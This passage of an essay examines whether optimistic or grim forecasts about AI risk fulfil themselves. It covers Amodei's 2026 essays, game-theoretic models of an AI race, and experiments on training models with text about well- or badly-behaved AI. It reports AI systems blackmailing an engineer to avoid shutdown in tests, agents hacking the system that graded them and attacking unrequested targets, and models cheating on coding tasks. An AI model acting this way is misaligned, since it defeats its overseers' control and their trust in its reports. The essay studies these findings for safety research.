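With a 75% credence in success, Amodei passes Marsili's test and can say that the odds are good without relying on the self-fulfilling defense. His example therefore cannot show that someone who privately expects failure may say the same.

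It does offer such a person a useful form of words, because Amodei's good odds depend on what people do. Suppose a pessimist gives humanity an 80% chance if it acts decisively and a 10% chance if it doesn't, and thinks there is only one chance in seven that it will act decisively. The pessimist's overall credence in success is:

1/7 × 80% + 6/7 × 10% = 20%

This pessimist can honestly say, "If we act decisively, our odds are good," which is a conditional forecast like the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But most listeners will take the speaker for an optimist. To avoid misleading them, the pessimist would have to add that decisive action looks unlikely. Amodei goes some way toward this by calling it "deeply unclear" whether our political systems are mature enough for powerful AI and saying that his attempt to wake people up may be futile.

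Amodei also gives reasons for his hope, some of which readers can check. Thousands of researchers are working on safety, and new laws in California and New York make AI companies disclose their safety practices. His argument that humanity has saved itself at the last minute before is weaker, because a crisis that killed everyone would have left no record.

### Mowshowitz's criticism

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, mocks the last-minute rescue, writing that if that is the plan, it is Inspector Clouseau's plan. He thinks Amodei's essay is good in many ways, and it mildly improved his opinion of Anthropic, but he objects to how Amodei treats people who are more worried than Amodei is.

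His main complaint is that Amodei uses "doomerism" as a slur and doesn't engage with the worried side's real arguments. Many very worried people do not think doom is inevitable, and Soares has said he doesn't. An argument against believing in inevitable doom does not apply to somebody who puts the risk at 90%, but a reader could easily think it does.

Mowshowitz also explains the backlash differently, blaming a coordinated effort by people with political and economic power, and the passage of time, since every year without a disaster makes the warnings sound overblown. Neither he nor Amodei has data that could settle this. Like Soares, Mowshowitz wants blunter language. Amodei writes of "autonomy risks" where he could have written that everyone might die, which makes the message easier to ignore for people who would rather not hear it.

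Harlan Stewart, another critic Mowshowitz quotes, noticed that the burden of proof had shifted. In 2023 Anthropic said it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it wasn't. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". This is a drawback of optimism separate from its effect on morale, because someone who starts out believing the odds are good asks for proof of danger before slowing down, much as Clifford's shipowner could have asked for proof of a leak. Amodei did say that if strong evidence appeared, the rules should be equally strong.

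### Jensen Huang on frightened investors

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies depend on. In January 2026 he told the podcast *No Priors* that respected people had done a lot of damage by talking about the end of the world. According to TechSpot, he complained that "we're scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer", and said those investments also make AI more functional and productive.

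Huang's argument is fully self-fulfilling, because fear reduces investment, lower investment leaves AI less safe, and the grim forecast comes true. It is partly plausible, since customers want reliable systems and a prosperous company can afford more testing. But Huang lumps safety together with usefulness and productivity, and investment that makes AI more powerful can also make it more dangerous.

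There is also little sign that investors were afraid. Amodei says Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold during a year in which it argued publicly for regulation. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that by September the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Investment might have grown even faster without the warnings, but Huang does not estimate how much investment they discouraged.

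The obvious objection is that Huang profits from optimism. The more AI grows, and the fewer restrictions it faces, the more chips he can sell, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. Erik Gordon, a business professor quoted there, agrees that Huang is promoting his business but thinks he is also a genuine optimist. Huang's financial interest doesn't make his claims false or insincere, but it does mean that listeners should give little weight to how confident he sounds.

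Huang uses the same objection against others. In January he called the intentions of chief executives who ask for regulation "deeply conflicted", and in September he suggested that the cybersecurity industry was encouraging fear to sell products. If a commercial interest discredits fear, it also discredits hope, so both sides need evidence from sources without a commercial interest.

By July Huang was making a stronger claim, calling the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense" in an interview with Axios (2026). If he is right, there is no catastrophe for investment to avert, and the self-fulfilling argument is irrelevant. Axios describes Huang as influential with the Trump administration, so his claim could still do harm by making officials complacent.

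### Why pessimism about slowing can fulfill itself

Near the end of the January essay, Amodei writes that stopping AI or even substantially slowing it is "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and nobody could enforce an agreement with them. He sees room only for "a slight moderation", in which democracies deny their rivals advanced chips, gain a lead of a few years and use some of that time to build AI more carefully.

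Most of this is a forecast of what other developers will do, and making such a forecast can help it come true. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to slow down or race. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them, using invented numbers.

| Its choice | The other slows | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both like mutual slowing best, because it gives them time to make their systems safe. The worst outcome for either is to slow down alone and watch the other win. Let *p* be how likely a developer thinks the other is to slow. On average, slowing is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing pays when

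4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* > 2/3

If each side thinks the other is 50% likely to slow, the expected payoff is 2 for slowing and 2.5 for racing. So both race, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both slowed. Each also sees the other race, which confirms its suspicion. As in a bank run, there are two stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what people expect of one another.

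A developer that publicly calls slowing untenable lowers *p*, because it gives its rivals a reason to expect everyone else to race and signals that it will probably race too. "If we don't build it, others will" may be true, but every company can say it about the others. Amodei leads one of these companies, so his forecast is partly about his own decision. Marušić objects to promises to "try" on similar grounds.

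The problem is harder with more developers. Suppose there are five, and slowing is worthwhile only if all of them do it. Even if each developer thinks every rival is 90% likely to slow, independently of the others, the chance that all four rivals slow is 0.9⁴, or about 65.6%. That is just below the two-thirds needed to make slowing worthwhile, so all five race.

Optimism about a rival doesn't always help. Suppose racing alone has a payoff of 5 because the winner takes over the whole market. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p*, the value of slowing, for every *p*. Even a developer who is certain that its rival will slow does best by racing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and only a change in the payoffs can end it, such as a penalty for racing or a discovery that makes winning less attractive. If Amodei is right that AI is such a "glittering prize",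 this may be the real game, in which case his pessimism was accurate and did no harm.

Even in the first game, a confident falsehood is a poor way to raise *p*. Suppose a mediator falsely tells each developer that the other has already decided to slow, and each independently has a 60% chance of believing it. Believers slow down and doubters race. The average payoff rises from 2 to 2.48, but believers average only 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, when they would have averaged 2.6 by racing. An inspector who could show each developer that the other had slowed would raise both payoffs to 4.

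### Talk of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish the dangers of an actual AI race from the dangers of talking as though there were one. They worry that such talk encourages developers to cut corners on safety and makes cooperation harder, and suggest describing AI as a shared project that could benefit everyone.

In the game, talking about AI as a race can change two numbers. Saying "China will never stop" lowers *p*, and saying "Whoever gets there first wins everything" raises what people think they would gain by racing alone. The second claim may do more damage, because once developers believe that racing alone is worth 5, no reassurance about their rivals will make them slow down.

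American politicians have heard both messages many times. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, addressed a full-page newspaper advertisement to President Trump the day after attending his inauguration, telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the struggle between the United States and China partly to the idea that the first country to build something like human-level AI wins. Anthropic also argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead in developing AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

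Some of this talk may simply be accurate. If China would race whatever Americans said, keeping quiet about it would not slow it down.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, objected that people who thought AI might kill everyone had hardly considered slowing it, often because they assumed they were in an arms race. She doubted the payoffs usually assumed for such a race, because winning may be worth nothing if the winner cannot control what it has built. She also listed technologies that people have held back, including human cloning and geoengineering. None of these was already earning companies billions of dollars, so the examples show that restraint is possible, but not that it would be easy for AI.

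The essay *America First* makes the related point that people who know how slow and difficult global coordination is may give up on it without trying. But they need China's agreement only if China could otherwise overtake the United States, and the essay considers whether the United States has a large enough lead to slow down alone. For a slowdown shorter than the lead, *p* would hardly matter.

### September 2026: the call to slow down

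On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", though he did not call their safety work fake. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports him saying that researchers can see the dangers but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. This belief corresponds to the low value of *p* in the game.

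Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right. He estimated a greater than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, and wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to have one. His estimate doesn't contradict Amodei's view that the odds are good, because a risk greater than 10% can still leave survival much more likely than extinction. But readers of the January essay would have wanted to know that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan.

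Four days after the resignation, Amodei changed his message. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," and gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Second, in the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI's agents had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet. In January he had complained about language reminiscent of science fiction, and this forecast might have fitted that description, but he now had an incident to base it on.

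He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared pausing then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show much more clearly what can go wrong. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment.

His plan had three steps:

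1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check that everyone complies.

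Amodei's two reasons are about how dangerous AI has become, and do not address his own objection from January that rivals would carry on regardless. The first step of the plan begins to address it. If evaluators can confirm that a company is keeping its word, its rivals can raise their estimate of *p* without trusting its chief executive. Amodei may also have changed his mind less than it first appears, because he asked for less than the slowdown he had ruled out and said that progress "will still seem fast".

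His rivals responded well. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who agreed and said the subject had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. Altman promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also agreed within hours, according to Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. In the January essay, Amodei had expected these rivals to keep building. Agreeing is easy, though, and Altman's promise covered evaluators but set no limit on speed.

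### The White House

President Trump was much less receptive. On September 13 he said "negative forces" were predicting things that wouldn't happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He also told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). A day later he called the risks a "hoax" and presented himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*).

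"Whoever wins with AI wins" is a claim about the prize, and anyone who accepts it will see the game in which racing alone yields 5. The remark about negative forces is a confident public statement that catastrophe will not happen. Trump used it as a reason to do less, which is the opposite of what the self-fulfilling defense predicts, although this is only one case and he had other reasons. *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that in July, after the Hugging Face attack, Trump had said he was considering controls but did not want to "come in second to China".

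The resistance was partial. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and it later issued an accord that recommended outside evaluators for the whole industry. Both steps were small, but Amodei (2026) welcomed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. On September 15, Garekar (2026) had judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that significant safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before major incidents. People who took such forecasts as certain would have had no reason to ask for the hotline.

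### What Anthropic did on November 30

In the second essay, published on November 30, Amodei argued that the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments choose, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He proposed laws on testing, outside evaluators and the speed of progress, and said Anthropic had begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily.

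Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that calls this delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

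The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated how much time these steps would gain. The table gives the median estimates published by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

| Step | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one training run | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it automates nearly all white-collar work |
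| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 and for every improved model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians come from wide ranges, and the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay. The effect is small, probably because Anthropic's other research continues, so its next model will start late but benefit from six more weeks of ideas. The delay also reassures rivals less than you would expect from its length, because a company that loses little ground by waiting six weeks has not shown that it would slow down if that meant losing the lead. Lifland still sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice.

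Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about whether anyone can stop developing AI. Amodei still calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would need an agreement. They would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This plan would test Amodei's assumption, in his January essay, that China is unwilling to slow down.

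Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that good choices will make the risks small. He adds that Amodei "has to take this position", because otherwise Anthropic's strategy of building powerful AI to make it safer would make no sense. People raise the same objection against Huang, and it is just as fair here. Amodei may be right, but he would have a strong motive to hold this position even if he were wrong.

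### Changed beliefs or changed evidence?

The game can separate two explanations of the September events. New evidence about danger changes the payoffs. New beliefs about rivals change *p*. Suppose the Hugging Face attack convinced developers that racing was riskier than they had thought, and lowered the value of racing alone from 3 to 2 and of racing together from 2 to 1. Slowing now pays when

4*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1/3

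Two developers who each thought the other 50% likely to slow down would have raced before the attack and slowed down after it, without changing their opinion of each other.

The order of events suggests that evidence came first. The attack was in July, and Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the pace of progress for weeks before Amodei's essay. Nothing similar followed the hopeful essay in January. Security experts interviewed for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) thought the incidents on record justified tighter oversight but not panic. A person could therefore support Amodei's first step without sharing anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction.

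Beliefs about rivals probably changed as well. A company can spend weeks thinking about slowing down without knowing that its competitors are thinking about it too. Once Amodei and Altman had both said in public that they were considering it, each had better reason to expect the other to cooperate. They did this by saying what they were willing to do and inviting outsiders to check, and neither had to predict that humanity would avert a catastrophe. The most prominent forecasts that week, Coxon's and Hubinger's, were both grim. Those forecasts came before the call and may have made it easier to issue, but the order alone does not prove that they did.

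A third explanation is money. Karpf argues that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down, and a leader has the most to gain from a slowdown that leaves it in front. In the companion piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of shares. Money is a weaker explanation for why companies that were behind agreed, unless they expected to lose nothing by agreeing. Karpf adds that bank supervisors are effective because governments can punish the banks, whereas Amodei's evaluators would have no such power behind them. In the game, inspection without penalties raises *p* only if nobody has much to gain by cheating.

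Whether Amodei's January pessimism did any harm depends on whether his rivals would have agreed to slow down then. If they would have, calling a slowdown untenable may have lost eight months, much as MIRI may have lost years by expecting little of the public. If they became willing only because of the events of the summer, his pessimism did no harm. Altman mentioned discussions in "recent weeks", which slightly favors the second possibility. But companies that expect one another to race have little reason to discuss slowing down, so their silence before the summer is consistent with both.

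## Hopeful writing about AI as training data

Hopeful writing about AI might do good even if it persuades nobody, unlike the confident statements in the cases so far, which could do good only if people believed them. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the public internet. This stage is called pretraining. The collection includes novels, news reports and research papers about how AI systems behave, and a model that later has to act as an AI assistant may draw on them to work out what an AI assistant does. If they mostly describe machines that deceive people, the model may do the same, so hopeful writing about honest and helpful machines could partly make itself true by giving the model better examples to follow.

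Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a small demonstration in which researchers trained a model on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Something similar seems to have happened by accident at Anthropic. The company reported that during training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's research, probably because it had learned from transcripts the company had published.

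Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that if a powerful model learns to predict a blog post about how powerful models will probably have bad goals, it becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. He wanted researchers to test this and AI companies to act quickly if the tests confirmed it. He later told Transformer that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that the misbehavior researchers find in AI systems closely resembles what people had predicted online. The predictions may have been right, researchers may look only for what they expect, or the models may have learned the behavior from the predictions. Only an experiment that varies the training text can tell these explanations apart.

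### The first controlled experiment

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compared four models whose training text differed in what it included about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which is far fewer than the leading models have. Each learned from about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed nearly everything about AI, about 9% of the text. The other two learned from ordinary text plus documents that other AI models had written for the experiment, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set, AI systems faced high-stakes choices and chose well, and in the other they chose badly. The documents looked like research papers, news articles or passages of science fiction, and they gave the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative.

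The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which a model picks the bad action, averaged over eight ways of presenting the question. The added documents covered situations similar to those in the 2,671 questions based on AI safety articles, but not those in the 1,503 questions based on textbooks, so the textbook questions test whether the effect carries over to new situations.

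| What the model read | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with nearly everything about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The added text about well-behaved AI had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. The case against grim writing is weaker. Adding text about badly behaved AI raised the score by only six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones. Removing text about AI improved the score by more, but the filter took out neutral and hopeful passages along with the grim ones, so it's unclear which kind had done the harm. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the 45% may partly reflect a small model's confusion rather than a leaning towards bad behavior.

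After pretraining, developers train a model further on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers before releasing it. This stage is called post-training. After Tice and colleagues post-trained their models and instructed them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI still did better than the one trained on ordinary text, choosing badly on 9% of the article questions compared with 34%. Oddly, the model trained on extra text about bad AI also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train out of a model that has seen examples of it.

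Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the hopeful text only in the last tenth of training. The text had a fairly small drawback, lowering average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

But the models only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task with real tools. They were too small to attempt such tasks. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the differences could be luck. They also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The leading companies now use it heavily.

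### A larger model and harder tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, filled in some of these gaps. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI that Tice and colleagues had published, one on the same number about badly behaved AI, and one on neither. This stage is called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and post-training. All three versions then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, with no safety training.

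On the questions from the earlier study, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller and all three did much better than the small models had. In ordinary conversations, training on writing about good AI and about bad AI had mostly similar effects, and both versions did at least as well as the one trained on neither. On one test of concern for human well-being, the version trained on writing about bad AI behaved better. The researchers also tested the models as agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Some tasks tempted them to break rules secretly, and others were coding problems they could pass only by cheating. On average, the three versions did not differ significantly.

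| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Text about well-behaved AI | About 5.5 billion tokens, spread through training | About 340 million tokens, after pretraining |
| Post-training | Example conversations and preferred answers, some about safety | Example answers and reinforcement learning, none about safety |
| Tests | Two-choice questions | The same questions, conversations and agent tasks |

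OpenAI found that reinforcement learning influenced behavior more than the documents did. That probably doesn't explain everything, because a difference remained on the two-choice questions after the same training. The models also seem to have learned only a narrow lesson from the documents. Tice and colleagues never tested their models in conversations or on agent tasks, so the large effect they found might have faded there too. The smaller amount of text is a less likely reason. The late-training version from Tice and colleagues used only about 500 million tokens and still worked well, although a larger model may need more.

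Tomek Korbak, the OpenAI study's first author, pointed out that the result "cuts both ways", because expectations that AI will be misaligned fade as well. So if the result holds for the leading models, neither hopeful nor grim writing about AI affects them much.

### Evidence from Anthropic and from stress tests

Anthropic got better results when it tried to stop Claude from blackmailing people in a test where the model learns that a company is about to shut it down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained a model on fictional stories about admirable AI and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% of trials, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of training on documents about these principles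 lasted through reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to problems. The benefit may have lasted in Anthropic's case and faded in OpenAI's because good examples keep their effect only when later training reinforces the same behavior. Anthropic also found a more efficient tool than hopeful documents. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises users about ethical dilemmas cut misbehavior on a group of similar tests from 22% to about 3%.

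In May, Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic believed the blackmail came originally from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Simon Lermen objected in *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* that the research seemed only vaguely related to this claim. ("Hyperstition" is a popular name for the idea that writing about something helps bring it about.) The objection is mostly right. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had another name, which suggests that it was falling back on what it had learned in pretraining. But they did not test whether removing the stories about evil AI would stop the blackmail, and good stories could help even if those stories had not caused the problem.

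The most thorough independent test, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. The researchers had models of up to 110 billion parameters choose crews for imaginary trading ships. They trained one model on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules even when doing so costs money, then on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When fairness and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 examples to favor profit over the charter.

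Both versions of the model still endorsed the charter at similar rates when the researchers asked about it. A developer who only asked the model about its values would have concluded that the documents had worked.

Hopeful documents would be most valuable in situations that developers forget to cover in later training. Baines and colleagues tested this by leaving two of the charter's seven rules out of the practice examples. Training on documents about the charter raised one model's compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53%, and another's from 26% to 37%. The benefit shrank when the documents described the rules without showing anyone following them. A general assurance that AI will behave well contains even less for a model to imitate.

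### Why some forecasters keep publishing grim scenarios

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AI can end up killing everyone, and some readers complained that future models would learn from it. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group gives several reasons for carrying on.

Its main reason is that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does. Claude behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, although the internet is full of stories about murderous robots. The group discusses an Anthropic experiment in which a model cheated more after being trained on fake documents that described Claude as a habitual cheat, but even simple post-training aimed at its behavior removed most of the effect. The OpenAI study supports this argument, but the gap between 9% and 34% in the earlier study counts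 against it. A reader replied that a model may fall back on characters from pretraining in situations its later training didn't cover. Anthropic's researchers have since given much the same explanation for the blackmail.

The group also calls anything it writes "a drop in the ocean". That reasoning applies to a single hopeful speech as much as to a grim scenario. A 1,500-word speech is roughly 2,000 tokens, so matching the 5.5 billion tokens that Tice and colleagues added would take nearly three million speeches, and leading models learn from far more text than theirs did.

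Even a large number of speeches might not help, because the documents that worked described particular AI systems making good choices in particular situations. "Humanity will avert catastrophe" doesn't describe an AI. A hopeful speech about how governments will catch and shut down a rogue system even gives the model an example of bad behavior.

Finally, the group argues that if a superintelligent AI's behavior depends on odd details of its pretraining, its developers have already failed. They compare this to being locked in a self-driving car that picks its destination from the sum of all human writing, and begging people never to mention Death Valley. This is a good argument for finding better methods, but it doesn't show that those details are harmless in the meantime.

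### Thousands of novels about good AI

The AI Futures Project also wrote that if grim stories really made AI worse, that would be good news, because a million stories about good AI would then make it better. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the post, thought at the time that this was a joke. He later announced a $5,000 grant to Aaron Silverbook, who planned to have AI write about five thousand novels in which AI goes well. The money was for computing, and nobody had yet worked out how to get the novels into companies' training data.

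Tice and colleagues used stories from Silverbook's team in some of their experiments. One collection consisted of 5,219 out-of-copyright stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful, steadfast AI companion. It helped much less than the short, factual-looking documents. The researchers suggest that this is because most of a novel is plot and scenery, and because small models may be unable to apply a lesson from everyday life to a high-stakes decision.

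The project then changed its approach. *Special Persona Training*, its second progress report, describes forty thousand stories of about ten thousand words each, in which angelic beings are unfailingly helpful to people in settings from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression. Researchers trained a model on the stories and then told it that it was one of these beings. This produced a mild improvement, but blunt, repetitive statements that the beings are always good seemed to work better. The report's author became more pessimistic about fiction as an efficient way to shape a model's character, and suggested trying something closer to a cartoon for toddlers. The author also thought that misleading deployed models into thinking they were angels could cause a lot of confusion.

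### Documents that make themselves true

A writer known as nostalgebraist proposed a stranger use of training data. Suppose a company tries a new method for giving a model two personas with certain good qualities, and isn't sure that the method works. It writes articles reporting that the method succeeded and that its latest model has both personas, and trains the model on them. This technique is called synthetic document finetuning. The reasoning then goes as follows:

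1. The training makes "the method worked" part of the model's picture of the world.
2. The model therefore acts as it would if the method had worked.
3. The method's working consists in the model's acting that way, so the method has worked.

Nostalgebraist calls the idea "kind of wacky" but likes that it is "honest" if it works, because the articles end up describing the world accurately.

"Accurate" would be a better word. When the company wrote the articles, the model they described did not exist, and nobody knew whether it ever would. As with Sartre's prisoner, a statement turning out to be true doesn't settle whether the person who made it was honest.

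A better comparison is a letter. Someone about to leave for Lisbon can honestly write "I have moved to Lisbon" in a letter that will arrive after the move, because the reader will rely on it only when it is true. But the writer must expect to have moved by then. Likewise, a company that is 90% sure the training will succeed can sincerely write its articles from the point of view of the finished model. If it gives the method a 30% chance, it is writing something it thinks will probably still be false after the training. This may not count as a lie on the traditional definition, since a lie must be told to another person and a language model may not be a person. But the company would still be trying to make the model believe something the company itself doesn't.

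Some claims in the articles might never come true. If the articles include invented laboratory results to make the success more convincing, those results stay false even if the model behaves perfectly, just as the claim about the test at Oak School stayed false.

The company could leave such inventions out. Nostalgebraist suggests that a capable model that knows this kind of training is effective might accept that the method worked because training on reports of its success was enough to make it work. In that case, the articles could explain their purpose and would not need to deceive the model. Deposit insurance likewise works without deceiving depositors.

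Related experiments give little reason to expect such articles to work reliably. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, meaning cheating to get a high score, as compatible with good behavior. The documents were meant to keep a model that learned to cheat from becoming misaligned in other ways, but they did not. The ship dispatchers suggest that a model may also repeat what the articles claim about it but behave differently.

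### Why a public audience is different

In nostalgebraist's scheme, the articles describe the same model that learns from them. Like James's climber, the model can make its belief true by its own actions, whereas a member of the public can't make it true that humanity will avert catastrophe. Even if the scheme succeeded completely, it would make only one model safe. A rival company's model could still be dangerous, and people could still misuse AI.

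The company can also test the model before anyone depends on it. If the personas are missing, the company can discard the model and the articles without having misled anyone. An optimist who persuades the public can't withdraw the belief as easily, and voters and investors will have acted on it before anyone finds out whether it was true.

This advantage disappears if the company publishes the articles as news. Readers would think "the method worked" meant that it had already worked, and some might support releasing the model because of it. The statement would then mislead people, even if it also improved the model.

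### Training a model without misleading anyone

Developers don't need such publicity, because they choose what goes into the training data. Kutasov and colleagues describe their stories as "clearly fictional", and someone writing fiction isn't making claims about the real world. A company can write stories about an honest AI while telling the public that it thinks the risk of catastrophe is 30%.

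Some people also worry about deceiving the models. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* speculates that a capable model might recognize large numbers of artificial documents, conclude that its makers had tried to control its view of the world, and come to distrust them, like a child who learns that their parents have lied. There is no direct evidence for this. One person replied that there is "no reason to lie to the model at all", because developers can tell it that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. They doubted that labeling the stories this way would make them less effective, and cited a study in which the apparent reliability of a document's source made little difference to what models learned from it. The original author answered that this study used far less text than alignment pretraining does. Developers could test whether labeling matters by training one model on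 labeled stories and another on the same stories without labels.

Companies can filter out stories about AI villains, or label them as bad examples, without writing any fiction. Transformer reports that filtering works only if it catches roughly 90% of the problem texts, whereas a model trained on labeled stories may recognize similar ones that nobody has labeled. Filtering could also keep a model from learning how researchers monitor it. But in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, filtering helped less than adding positive examples, perhaps because a model trained without texts about AI in difficult situations has no examples of what a good AI would do in them.

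These methods also weaken the complaint that Yudkowsky and other pessimists are teaching AI to be dangerous. If researchers later find that grim books make models worse, a company can leave those books out of its training data, and people can still read them.
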